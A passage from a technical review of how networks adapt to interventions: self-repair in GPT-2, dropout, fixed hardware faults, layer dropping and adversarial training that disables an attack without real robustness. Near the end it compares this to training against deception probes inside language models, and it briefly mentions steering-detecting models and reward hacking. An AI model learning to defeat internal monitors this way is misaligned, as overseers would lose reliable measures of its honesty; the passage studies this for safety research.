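Here E is the later component's contribution to the verdict, and *own* is the part that doesn't depend on the signal. The signal's strength, λ, is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the researchers remove the difference between true and false, and −1 when they reverse it. The slope γ is fixed. For example, if *own* is 0.5 and γ is −1.5, the component contributes −1 in the intact model and 0.5 without the signal. This change can look like compensation, even though the component follows the same rule in both cases.

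Of the 81 later components the researchers tested, 52 had a reliably negative slope and 16 a positive one. These proportions may not hold elsewhere, because the researchers chose components that promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. In GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line, all with negative slopes.

Gong and colleagues instead describe backup heads as dormant, and prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look like an irrelevant component in standard tests of the intact model. The two groups disagree about what backup heads do before the damage, but in both accounts the response is already fixed in the weights. The form of the response matters less for predicting what further training would do than whether the later component can do the damaged component's job.

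Some abilities have no obvious backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the connections that four models use to represent whether something is alive. After removing these connections, the researchers used the same method to search for a replacement circuit and found almost nothing. Their search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

### How spare routes arise in training

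Training can move a function from one attention head to another without any intervention. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) follows three models with about a billion parameters as they learn induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The ability emerged early and remained, but the heads responsible for it changed. In one model, the two heads most specialised for induction at the start had almost entirely lost that role by the end. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a model of 14 million parameters learning to handle words with several meanings. Ablating one head hurt performance early in training, ablating another hurt it later, and ablating both hurt it more consistently.

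If abilities move between heads like this, some heads may keep part of an ability that other heads now provide. McGrath and colleagues suggest that redundancy may also develop because gradient descent occasionally breaks a component, and a network that can tolerate the failure would do better during training. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is a conjecture.

A simpler explanation for copy suppression may be that training strengthens it to correct overconfident copying, and that self-repair is a by-product. In the smaller Pythia models, the middle layers favour the right name more strongly than the final output does, and later layers reduce the excess. Gupta and colleagues examined four models at several points in training and found that suppression broadly rose and fell with this excess. But the excess disappeared from the averages when they compared the right name with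 all other tokens instead of with the wrong name. They add that only interventions during training could establish the cause.

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on 6,360 sentences from the name task without ablating any heads, and found that self-repair grew during training. For one name mover, it grew steadily at first and then changed abruptly. One backup head became a name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8 logits. The suppressing heads also became stronger. Chhabra and colleagues suspect that dropout and a growing number of backup heads caused the increase in self-repair, but did not test this.

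They measure repair in logits rather than as a share of the damage. After three epochs, the model's average lead for the right name was 11.6 logits, compared with about 3.6 in the original model, so the repair may have grown mainly because this lead grew. The experiment still shows that self-repair can increase when training includes no deliberate damage. Self-repair in a finished model is therefore not evidence that the model learned to compensate for an intervention.

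### From self-repair to learned compensation

Self-repair shows that some networks have spare routes before any training pressure, but only when the repair comes from backup components. A backup head can replace a missing ability, whereas LayerNorm only enlarges whatever remains and weaker suppression can return no more than the suppressing heads were removing. In the earlier toy network with two paths, penalizing one path achieved little if the other was easy to use. A backup head is also easy to use, since it does part of the job before the weights change.

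This suggests that training would easily compensate for an intervention on a component with strong backups, but strong backups also leave training less to correct. Removing GPT-2 Small's name movers reduces the 2.57-logit lead by only 0.28, so the loss may rise little and produce only small gradients. An ablation without any self-repair would produce larger gradients, but the network would have to learn a replacement mechanism. We therefore can't use the amount of self-repair to predict how much a network will learn, or how quickly.

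Training may also restore the original mechanisms if nothing blocks them. Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on sentences with wrong names, which damaged the name movers, and then retrained it on correct sentences. Within a few epochs, the model recovered its original mechanisms. This recovery was learned, but the model didn't need an alternative mechanism because the intervention had ended.

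Researchers could test whether learned compensation builds on self-repair by fine-tuning GPT-2 Small on the name task with the name movers ablated. They would also need to fine-tune a second copy without the ablation, because ordinary fine-tuning on this task strengthens backup heads too. They could then ablate the name movers in both copies and remove the original backup heads. If the copy trained with the ablation lost most of the performance it had recovered, training would have built on the existing backup heads, whereas a small loss would mean training had found other ways to compensate.

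Such an experiment should also compare sets of heads whose removal causes the same initial loss but which differ in how much the backup heads repair, to see whether training recovers faster where the backups are stronger. Freezing the backup heads' weights in some runs would test whether recovery depends on changing them. Researchers could exclude repair by normalisation by using the versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm from *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), which have only slightly higher loss than the originals.

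## Does it matter whether the disturbance is random or fixed?

Whether the disturbance is random or fixed matters because gradient descent lowers the loss only under the disturbances that occur in training. Dropout removes different units at each step, so the weights have to work under many disturbances. When the disturbance is fixed, the weights can come to depend on it. If researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Small with its name movers ablated, for example, the same heads would be missing at every step, and the weights could adapt to their absence.

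### Dropout

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, introduced dropout to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits accidents of its training examples and then does worse on new ones. It works like this:

1. For each training example, the program switches off every hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) with probability 0.5.
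2. The forward and backward passes run through the units that remain, and the weights change to reduce the loss of this thinned network.
3. The next example gets a new random selection.
4. After training, all the units stay on. The researchers halve the units' outgoing weights, because twice as many units are now active.

In ordinary training, a unit can learn to correct the mistakes of particular other units. These corrections may work well on the training data but fail on new data. With dropout, Hinton and colleagues argue, "a hidden unit cannot rely on other hidden units being present", so it has to learn something useful in many different contexts. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the best published result for a standard network was 160 errors on 10,000 test images. Dropout reduced this to about 130, and to about 110 when the researchers also dropped 20% of the pixels.

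Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, looked for the effect inside the network by training two networks, one with dropout and one without, to reconstruct images of digits. Both did about equally well, but individual units seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots in the network with dropout and nothing meaningful in the other. This was judged by eye, and the lower error on new images could have other causes, since dropout also penalises large weights. That penalty probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, though, because adding dropout to an ordinary penalty on squared weights cut the error on MNIST from 1.62% to 1.25%.

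### Why random damage spreads the work

In linear regression, the effect of dropout has an exact formula. Suppose a model predicts y as a weighted sum of its inputs, Σ wᵢxᵢ. Training keeps each input with probability p and divides the ones it keeps by p, so that the average prediction stays the same. Let rᵢ be 1 if input i stays and 0 if it drops out. The prediction is then

ŷ = Σ (rᵢ/p) wᵢxᵢ

Its mean is Σ wᵢxᵢ. Each rᵢ has variance p(1 − p), so the variance of the prediction is ((1 − p)/p) Σ wᵢ²xᵢ². The expected squared error of any random prediction is the squared error of its mean plus its variance, which gives

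E[(y − ŷ)²] = (y − Σ wᵢxᵢ)² + ((1 − p)/p) Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²

Averaged over the random masks, dropout adds a penalty on squared weights. The penalty grows as dropout removes more inputs, and it is largest for weights on inputs with large values.

Now suppose two inputs are copies of the same feature. Both equal 1, the target is 1, and p is 0.5, so training doubles any copy that isn't dropped.

| Weights | Outputs under dropout | Average squared error |
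|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 2 or 0, equally often | 1.0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 half the time, otherwise 2 or 0 | 0.5 |

With nothing dropped, both settings give exactly the right answer. Ordinary gradient descent gives both weights the same gradient, so the difference between them never changes. Under dropout, the penalty pulls the larger weight down harder, and the difference shrinks to zero. The penalty also shrinks both weights below 0.5. The loss is lowest when each is 1/3, which gives an output of 0.67 with nothing dropped. This shrinkage affects the output less when there are more copies. With ten, the output is 0.91.

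A real network has many features to represent and a limited number of units. Srivastava and colleagues expect that it won't simply make many copies of each unit, because copying is inefficient, like repeating a message to send it over a noisy line. More efficient codes spread several messages over the same symbols.

*Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) shows that, for models such as logistic regression, dropout is approximately a penalty on squared weights after the features are rescaled. *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2019) studies deep networks without nonlinearities, where dropout favours weights that make the random sub-networks give similar outputs. Deep nonlinear networks have no such exact formula.

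Dropout's disturbance also has a fixed part. If training drops half the units without scaling up the outputs of the rest, half of the signal is missing on average at every step, and the weights grow to compensate. That is why Hinton and colleagues had to halve the weights after training. Only the random variation around this average leads the network to spread its computation across many units.

### Why fixed damage creates dependence

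The earlier two-path network overshot its target when a researcher cut one path throughout training and then restored it, and the two copies behave the same way. If both weights start at 0.5 and the researcher silences copy 1 throughout training, with no rescaling, the weight on copy 2 grows to 1 while the weight on copy 1 stays at 0.5. Restoring copy 1 then gives an output of 1.5.

Let L(w, m) be the loss with weights w under mask m. Training with random damage minimises the average of L(w, m) over many masks, while training with fixed damage minimises L(w, m₀) for a single mask m₀. The fixed-damage objective does not limit the loss under any other mask, including the one that leaves every part on.

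Weight decay, which many training recipes include, can largely remove this kind of dependence. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so over a long enough run it would bring the unused weight on copy 1 close to zero. Restoring copy 1 would then do little harm.

### Faulty hardware

Computer hardware provides natural examples of fixed damage. A memristor is an electronic component that can store a weight as an adjustable conductance, but some memristors get stuck at one value. Li, Belkin and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient and self-adaptive in-situ learning in multilayer memristor neural networks*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits on an array in which 11% of the memristors were stuck. The training algorithm had no information about the faults, but it used the outputs of the physical array, so the faults affected the errors it was reducing.

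The network classified 91.71% of the test images correctly, 2.4 percentage points less than a simulated network without faults. In simulations, accuracy stayed above 60% even with half of the memristors stuck at low conductance, but those stuck at high conductance did much more harm. When the researchers simulated loading weights from a network trained elsewhere, accuracy fell quickly as the number of faults rose. This is good evidence that training compensated for the faults, since a network that merely tolerated them would have stayed accurate with the loaded weights too.

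Li and colleagues could not repair the stuck memristors to see whether the network had come to depend on them. In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) could vary the damage. They studied chips that run at a low voltage to save energy, which flips some of the bits that store the network's weights. Each chip has its own pattern of flipped bits. Raising the voltage removes some of the errors without adding new ones.

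They trained an image classifier with one fixed pattern of errors in 2.5% of its bits. With that pattern present, it misclassified 7.87% of test images. When they removed 60% of the bit errors, it misclassified 14.14%. The toy network also did worse when copy 1 came back. Limiting the size of the weights during training made this effect much smaller, and the share of misclassified images rose only from 7.41% to 8.50%. But when the researchers replaced the fixed pattern with random errors in 2.5% of the bits, the same weight-limited network misclassified 61.59% of the images.

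By contrast, when training used new random bit errors at every step, reducing the errors afterward helped. A network trained with errors in 1% of its bits misclassified 7.41% of images under random errors at that rate, 6.36% at half the rate, and 4.90% without any errors. Similar networks also did well with error patterns measured on real chips, which they had not encountered in training.

Randomness was not the only reason for the good results. The random training also included the loss with undamaged weights, which helps explain why the network performed well without errors. On their own, the random errors produced more weights of extreme size and did not make the network rely on its weights more evenly. Stutz and colleagues attribute the redundancy mainly to the limit on weight size.

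### Removing whole layers

In *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016) randomly skipped blocks of a residual network during training. Residual networks are image classifiers whose blocks add their outputs to a running sum, as transformer layers do. The network had 54 blocks, and the chance of skipping a block rose steadily from almost zero at the start of the network to a half at the end, so about 40 blocks were active in a typical training step. This reduced the error from 6.41% to 5.25% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but did not improve results on the much larger ImageNet.

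Huang and colleagues used every block at test time, so their results show that randomly removing blocks during training can improve the complete network. Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, tested whether a network trained this way can work without some of its layers. They trained a 16-layer language model while dropping each layer with probability 0.2, a method they call LayerDrop, and then deleted every other layer. Without further training, the remaining eight layers had a perplexity of 20.78 on validation text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and the complete model scored 18.3 on test text. Further training lowered the eight-layer model's perplexity only to 20.56, so the deletion had left little for more training to repair.

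The eight-layer model also did better than models of that depth trained from scratch, while a model trained without LayerDrop performed poorly after the same kind of cut. If layers drop out independently, training would produce that selection of eight about once in 2.3 million draws, so the model's tolerance for the cut must have come from training on other selections. The tolerance had limits, and deleting the first or last eight layers together was especially harmful.

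Networks can also tolerate missing layers without being trained to. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted single blocks from an ordinary 54-block residual network. The error hardly changed unless the deleted block was one of the few that shrink the image. In VGG, an older design in which each layer receives only the previous layer's output, deleting any layer reduced performance to chance.

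Veit and colleagues explain this by counting paths. A signal can pass through each residual block or skip it, which gives 2⁵⁴ paths through the network. Deleting one block leaves half of them, but deleting ten blocks raised the error to about 20%. The running sum therefore gives a network some tolerance to deleted blocks even without training for it, and Fan and colleagues' comparison suggests that training with random removal adds much more.

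### Dropout in language models

Developers of large language models have mostly stopped using dropout. Pretraining usually goes through the data only once, so there is little overfitting to prevent. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained BERT, an older language model, and Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, with and without dropout. The models trained without dropout had lower loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout only for the first 35% of training was also worse than not using it at all.

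Liu and colleagues then tried to change facts that the BERT models had learned. One editing method, MEND, which converts gradients into changes to the weights, succeeded slightly more often in the models trained without dropout. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, so that an edit can miss some of them. This is plausible, but they didn't check whether such copies exist, and a method that edits activations worked equally well on models trained with and without dropout.

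If dropout creates redundancy, that redundancy should use up capacity. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports such an effect in small networks that had to judge whether certain groups of bits contained an odd number of ones. Dropout reduced the number of features they represented by up to half, and narrow networks lost the most. The proposed explanation is that each feature occupies more units, which leaves room for fewer features. This might also explain why dropout made Liu and colleagues' models less capable, though nobody has shown it in a language model.

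Transformers can contain a lot of redundancy even without dropout training. In *Understanding Transformer Encoder-Decoder Representations through Bernoulli Dropout* (2026), a transformer's internal vectors kept the direction needed for correct predictions when random masks removed much of their content, up to a sharp threshold. This doesn't show that dropout training caused the redundancy, and the Hydra effect appeared in a model that had never been trained with dropout.

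Training can also switch off parts of a network to encourage them to specialise. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) describes a model that learns which components to use for each input and switches off the others. Since the choice depends on the input and isn't random, components can specialise in the inputs for which they stay on.

### Fixed random feedback

A fixed disturbance can also enter the backward pass. Consider a network with hidden activity h = W₀x and output y = Wh, whose output has an error e. To adjust W₀, standard training sends the error back through Wᵀ, which contains the same weights as W. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, replaced Wᵀ with a matrix B of random numbers that never changed:

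ΔW₀ ∝ B e xᵀ

ΔW ∝ e hᵀ

At first, the signal Be pointed about 90° away from the correct signal Wᵀe, so it didn't help train the hidden layer. The angle soon shrank, although it never reached zero. Because B was fixed, this improvement had to come from W, which had moved into rough alignment with Bᵀ. The network learned as quickly as one with standard training, and its final error on handwritten digits was 2.1%, compared with 2.4% for standard training.

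A network with a single hidden unit shows how. Suppose the input and target are both 1, the input weight w₀ and output weight w both start at 0, and the feedback weight b is −1. The output is too low, but the feedback has the wrong sign, so w₀ becomes negative. The update to w is proportional to the error e times w₀, so w becomes negative too. The product of the two weights is then positive, and the output rises towards 1. With small steps, the weights settle near w₀ = −1.26 and w = −0.79. If b were +1, both weights would end up positive. In both cases, w takes the sign of b, so the feedback ends up with the correct sign.

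w can align with b because b stays fixed. If b's sign changed at random from step to step, the changes to w₀ would average out, and w would have nothing consistent to align with. The forward pass doesn't use the feedback weights B, so replacing B with Wᵀ after training leaves every output unchanged. A network can therefore adapt to a fixed disturbance during training without depending on it afterwards.

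*Meta-Learning Biologically Plausible Plasticity Rules with Random Feedback Pathways* (2022) finds that the method learns poorly in a network as deep as five layers. In *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Nøkland (2016) sends the output error directly to each hidden layer through fixed random connections, and reports that even very deep networks can then fit their training data perfectly.

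### Interventions that stay the same throughout training

Preventative steering adds the same vector at every step, and concept ablation removes the same directions. Because these disturbances are fixed, the weights can adapt to them specifically. This does no harm if the intervention is permanent, as with the stuck memristors. If developers plan to remove it, good performance during training is weak evidence of how the model will behave afterwards. They should test the model with the intervention removed and at intermediate strengths, since Stutz and colleagues' network got worse when only part of the damage disappeared.

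Varying the intervention can reduce the network's dependence on it. Suppose a researcher silences copy 1 on a random half of the training steps and never silences copy 2. The only weights that give the right output whether copy 1 is on or off are 0 for copy 1 and 1 for copy 2, and gradient descent finds them. Intermittent ablation therefore makes the network rely on copy 2 alone, without the overshoot that constant ablation caused. But the network still produces the same output, so this wouldn't help a developer who wanted to remove the behaviour.

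Randomizing the disturbance works less well when it is an added vector. In the earlier toy network, where a researcher added 3 to a hidden value on every step, the weights learned to subtract 3. If the researcher adds 3 on a random half of the steps, the weights learn to subtract 1.5, the average disturbance. Removing the intervention then leaves the outputs 3 too low instead of 6, but during training every output is either 3 too high or 3 too low.

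That toy network can't detect whether the 3 is present, but a language model might detect a steering vector in its own activations. It could then learn to respond differently when the vector is present, much as some inoculated models misbehave only when given the training prompt. Researchers who vary an intervention at random would therefore still need to test the model with strengths and prompts not used in training.

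## When does training against an attack only disable that attack?

A steering vector or a stuck memristor stays the same whatever the network learns. In *adversarial training*, a program computes each disturbance from the network's current weights, so training can change the disturbance too. The network may learn to give the right answer under a strong attack, or its weights may change so that the program stops finding strong attacks. Researchers can distinguish these outcomes better here than in most cases because they can test the network with stronger attacks.

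### Attacks with one step and with many

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail. Changing each colour value in a photograph by up to 8 levels out of 255 is hard to notice, but it can make an ordinary classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. Adversarial training uses such images as training data. In the formulation that Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, use, the aim is to find the weights θ that solve

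min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δ of ℓ(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ; θ) ]

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its correct label, and δ may change each colour value by at most ε. The inner maximisation searches for the change to each image that most increases the loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed images.

Finding the most harmful change exactly is impractical for a large network, so researchers approximate it with an attack. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) takes a single step:

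δ = ε · sign(∇ₓℓ)

This gradient is taken with respect to the image instead of the weights. FGSM moves every colour value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. That is the best possible attack if the loss changes linearly across the allowed range. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α, computes a new gradient before each one, and cuts δ back whenever it leaves the range:

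δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓℓ at x + δ), −ε, ε)

PGD can therefore follow a curved loss. But training with N steps of PGD takes roughly N times as long as ordinary training, while FGSM training takes about twice as long as ordinary training.

### Two solutions with the same training loss

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a flexible network can reach a low loss on FGSM's images either because no allowed change does much harm, or because harmful changes exist but the gradient at the original image doesn't lead FGSM to them.

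Suppose an attack may change one pixel by up to 8 levels, and the loss of two networks depends on the change like this:

| Change to the pixel | Loss of network A | Loss of network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| +2 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| +4 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| +8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In network B, the loss rises steeply at first, so FGSM takes its full step to +8, beyond the harmful changes. PGD with steps of 2 immediately finds a loss of 3.0 and then moves back and forth between +2 and +4. FGSM training computes the loss only at +8, where it is 0.1 for both networks, so it does not favor the robust one. Tramèr and colleagues compare network B to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by a shortcut its designers did not want.

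Kurakin and others trained Inception v3, an image classifier, on ImageNet against a one-step attack, a variant of FGSM that pushes an image towards the label the network considers least likely. Later tests showed signs that this training had only disabled that attack. On an ordinary copy of the classifier, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, but on the adversarially trained copy it reached only 7%. The trained network's gradients were longer on average (0.17 compared with 0.10), but they had become a worse guide to harmful changes, a problem researchers call *gradient masking*.

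Tramèr and colleagues also compared several attacks on the two copies. The table gives the share of test images that each copy misclassified.

| Attack | Ordinary copy | Adversarially trained copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step, as in training | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, computed on another network (Inception v4) | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| A random step, then a gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

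The trained network almost fully withstood the attack used in training. But an attack computed on a different network did more harm than one computed on the trained network itself, even though the second uses the network's own weights. Attacks also worked better when their first step was random than when it followed the trained network's gradient.

Training had weakened the one-step attack itself, not merely taught the network to memorise what such attacks look like. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by trying the attacks on Inception v4, which had no adversarial training. It misclassified 39.2% of the images made with the ordinary copy and 31.1% of those made with the trained copy. Training also brought some real robustness, since every attack in the table did less harm to the trained copy than to the ordinary one.

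### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues called a sudden form of this failure *catastrophic overfitting*. They trained a classifier with FGSM on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with ε at 8/255. It then classified 85.18% of ordinary images correctly, but none of the images that PGD had altered.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked such a run in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Around epoch 23, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM. So for more than 20 epochs, FGSM approximated the stronger attack well, and the network was becoming robust to both.

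During the collapse, the loss around each image became much less linear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. This cosine is 1 if the loss is linear, and it fell from 0.95 to 0.05. The gradient at an image then gave almost no information about the loss a full step away.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, varied the length of the FGSM step. Before the collapse, longer steps lowered accuracy more. Afterwards, steps of about 20% of the full length lowered it most, and accuracy recovered as the steps got longer, much as in network B. The classifier had formed a new region of correct answers around where full steps landed. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, call this "epsilon overfitting" and note that accuracy on FGSM's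 images can exceed accuracy on the originals.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also trained against a one-step version of DeepFool, an attack that chooses a different step length for each image. The attack's steps became shorter, and accuracy against PGD fell to zero over about 30 epochs, but this time no new region formed. Training had disabled DeepFool through its variable step length, whereas it had disabled FGSM through its fixed one.

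A very small network can fail in the same way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used FGSM to train a network with one layer of four filters, each detecting a small pattern. One filter became an edge detector that greatly amplified noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient cosine from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. They could not identify particular filters that were responsible in deep networks.

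*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) groups the collapse with backdoors, in which a network learns a special response to a trigger in its input. This would fit the high accuracy on FGSM's images if the altered pixels act as the trigger.

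### What prevents the collapse, and at what cost

Training with PGD is the most direct remedy. Wong and colleagues found that training with seven-step PGD gave 50.69% accuracy against a strong PGD attack but took 69 minutes. Training with FGSM started from a random point near each image gave 46.06% in 12 minutes. They suggested that random starts help by exposing the network to more varied changes.

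Andriushchenko and Flammarion disagreed, arguing that a random start helps because it makes the average change smaller, and the linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. Ordinary FGSM with its step shortened from 8/255 to 7/255 did about as well as FGSM with random starts (45.35% and 45.60%, both with early stopping). When they forced PGD to change every colour value by exactly ε, as FGSM does, the trained network was just as robust. Even with random starts, FGSM failed completely once ε reached 10/255.

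Masking part of the image also prevents the collapse. In *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) set a random 30% of pixels to zero before computing the attack, and the network reached 48.5% accuracy against PGD. Its accuracy on ordinary images was about four points lower than with random starts. Keeping the same mask for each image throughout training also prevented the collapse if the mask covered at least 40% of the pixels. So did giving each image a fixed pattern of noise, which is further evidence that the changes need not vary randomly from step to step.

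Another approach is to penalise curvature. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the loss when the gradients at neighbouring points differ in direction. It prevented the collapse even at large ε, but made training about three times slower because it requires differentiating through the gradients.

The remedy that takes the least compute is to stop training in time. After each epoch, Wong and colleagues tested the network with five-step PGD on one small batch and stopped training when accuracy dropped. The network they kept had 38.86% accuracy against PGD, but only 71.14% on ordinary images because training had ended early.

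Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than 20 methods with the same network and training schedule. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, a combination of four strong attacks. For each run they kept the version of the network that did best against ten-step PGD, so even training without a remedy gets credit for its robustness before any collapse. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10:

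| Training method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 1,996 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 1,902 |
| FGSM, wider random start (N-FGSM) | 78.6% | 47.8% | 1,941 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 5,612 |
| FGSM, start based on earlier gradients (FGSM-PGI) | 79.7% | 49.9% | 2,647 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 |

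The best one-step methods now come close to PGD in well under half the time. On larger images, though, FGSM-PGI needed four times as much memory as plain FGSM, and GradAlign took longer than PGD. Accuracy under AutoAttack also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points across three runs that used the ordinary random start.

A remedy that works on one dataset may fail on another. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, Teymourian and colleagues found that networks trained with N-FGSM had only 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 35.5% for their own method, SORA. SORA shortens the attack's steps when the loss is strongly curved, and also varies their length at random. Removing the adjustment for curvature lowered accuracy against PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. Removing the random variation lowered it only to 45.4%, although Teymourian and colleagues stress the value of variety.

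### How the weights reach the second solution

Network B's behavior explains why FGSM training doesn't correct the failure, but not why a network that has been robust for 20 epochs suddenly loses its robustness. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved a network's weights every 100 batches, along with a running average of its recent weights. Between two consecutive saves, the network's accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while its accuracy on ordinary images rose from 73% to 80%. With the averaged weights, accuracy against PGD stayed at 44–46% throughout.

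Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the attack at each point. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along this path, but after the collapse, robustness fell by 69–77%. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that hardly affects the loss, so gradient descent does not bring them back.

This differs somewhat from training that actively rewards a weaker attack, because the weight update treats δ as a fixed addition to the image, so no gradient directly favours weights that make δ less harmful. But weakening the attack may affect the loss more than it seems to. Pan trained with softened labels, which keep the loss well above zero even for a perfect classifier, so a 7.5% change could be a sizeable share of the loss that training can still remove. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, accuracy on the attacked images doubled.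 Drift could take the network to the edge of the collapse, and the lower loss on weakened attacks could then help keep it there.

A possible remedy for this drift is to replace the weights with their running average when accuracy against PGD drops by more than 8 points. Pan combined this with a one-step method that otherwise collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. None of the four runs with the safeguard collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, about the same as for PGD training in Pan and Yao's comparison. However, only one of the four runs triggered the safeguard, so there is little evidence that it prevents collapse. The timing of the reset also mattered greatly in that run. With a threshold of 10 points, it reset its weights one epoch later and ended at 7.94%. Resetting doesn't prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts too.

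Researchers can now detect the collapse shortly before it happens. Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradient used to make the attack with the gradient at the attacked image, both of which training already computes. In one run, the agreement between these gradients began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy against FGSM and accuracy against PGD visibly diverged. Pan found that a similar measure, the agreement between the directions of the training attack and of PGD, declined over 200 to 300 batches. A check made once per epoch would be too infrequent to catch either warning.

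### When disabling an attack is easier than resisting it

Whether training against FGSM only disables that attack depends on how hard its perturbations are to resist. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that FGSM and PGD training worked almost equally well for perturbations up to ε = 6/255. Larger perturbations are harder to resist, and a linear approximation is less accurate over larger distances. Even training with two-step PGD failed when ε was large enough. In the earlier toy network with two paths, the outcome similarly depended on how hard the alternative path was to use.

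Training can disable an attack without making the network robust when the attack is weak enough that distorting the loss surface is easier than becoming robust. A fixed rule, such as always taking a step of length ε, creates a specific weakness that training can exploit. Predictability seems to matter less, since fixed masks prevented the collapse and PGD worked when restricted to the same kind of changes as FGSM.

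Whether the attack depends on the network being trained also matters. Tramèr and colleagues computed some of their attacked images on other networks with fixed weights, so training could not weaken those attacks. On the resulting Inception v3 networks, the one-step attack reached 13% or 18% of the iterative attack's loss, instead of 7%. These networks better resisted attacks from unfamiliar networks, but iterative attacks computed on their own weights still succeeded.

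An attack left out of training reveals the failure only if it is strong enough. After the collapse in Pan's experiment, accuracy against three-step PGD rose to 86%, although ten-step PGD defeated the network. In another of Pan's runs, even ten-step PGD on the validation images did not reveal the failure after the network had lost its robustness on the test images. In Pan and Yao's results, a one-step method called SSAT scored 52.4% against ten-step PGD, close to N-FGSM's 53.6%, but under AutoAttack SSAT scored 38.3% and N-FGSM 47.8%.

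### The comparison with monitors inside a model

The accuracy of a deception probe, like that of FGSM, depends on the weights being trained, so developers need a held-out test to interpret a good score. FGSM also shows that training can disable a measurement without passing any gradient through it. This only slightly weakens the argument that indirect pressure on a probe is safe, because these classifiers start from random weights and train for many epochs, while fine-tuning a language model may include a penalty that keeps it close to its original behaviour.

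GradAlign is a more encouraging precedent. It includes a measured property of the network, the agreement between its gradients, in the loss. The trained network was robust to AutoAttack, which was not used in training, so the penalty did more than change the measurement.

It is easier to check whether an image classifier resists altered images than whether a language model is honest. Researchers know the correct label for each image, so they can tell when an altered one fools the classifier. For small networks, they can sometimes prove that no change within a set limit will succeed. Wong and colleagues verified 96.8% accuracy for a network that reads handwritten digits, under any change of up to 0.1 in pixel values that run from 0 to 1. There is no comparable proof that a language model isn't deceiving anyone, and researchers often have no label for whether a particular answer was deceptive.

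Researchers also know that a perfect attack would find the most harmful change within ε. They can get closer to it by adding steps, and training against the stronger attack then works. They can't define a perfect probe in the same way, because nobody can list all the ways a network might represent deception. The success of PGD training therefore doesn't show that a more accurate probe would be safe to train against.

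## What happens when training suppresses an internal structure?

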